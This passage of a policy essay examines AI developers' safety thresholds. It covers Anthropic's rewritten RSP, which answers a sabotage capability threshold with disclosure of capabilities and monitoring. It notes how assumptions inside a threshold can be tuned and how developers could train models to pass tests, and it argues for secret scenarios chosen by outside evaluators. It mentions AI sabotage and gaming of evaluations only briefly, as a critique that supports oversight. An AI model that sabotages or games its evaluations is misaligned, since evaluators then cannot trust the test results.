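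Expensive safeguards also give companies a reason not to admit crossing a threshold. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold could have required very expensive protections or even a pause. Anthropic now promises that when a model reaches the new threshold for sabotage, the company will describe the model's capabilities and how it monitors the model. This costs less, so Anthropic has less reason to avoid declaring that a model has reached the threshold, but a description doesn't stop an agent from doing harm.

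The more numbers a threshold contains, the more a company can adjust. In the invented threshold, reducing the assumed damage per break-in from $5m to $500,000 would allow ten times as many attempts. Uplift thresholds also leave room for judgement, since companies rarely say how much uplift is "material". But readers can easily see that this word is vague, whereas they might miss a convenient assumption behind a precise-looking limit.

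Publishing every assumption would let outsiders recalculate the limit, but that wouldn't be enough if the company also chose the test situations and decided which results to release. Williams and Freund make a similar complaint about Anthropic's current policy, under which the company still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. An outside evaluator could choose some of the situations and keep them secret until the test, which would also make it harder for a developer to train its model to pass.
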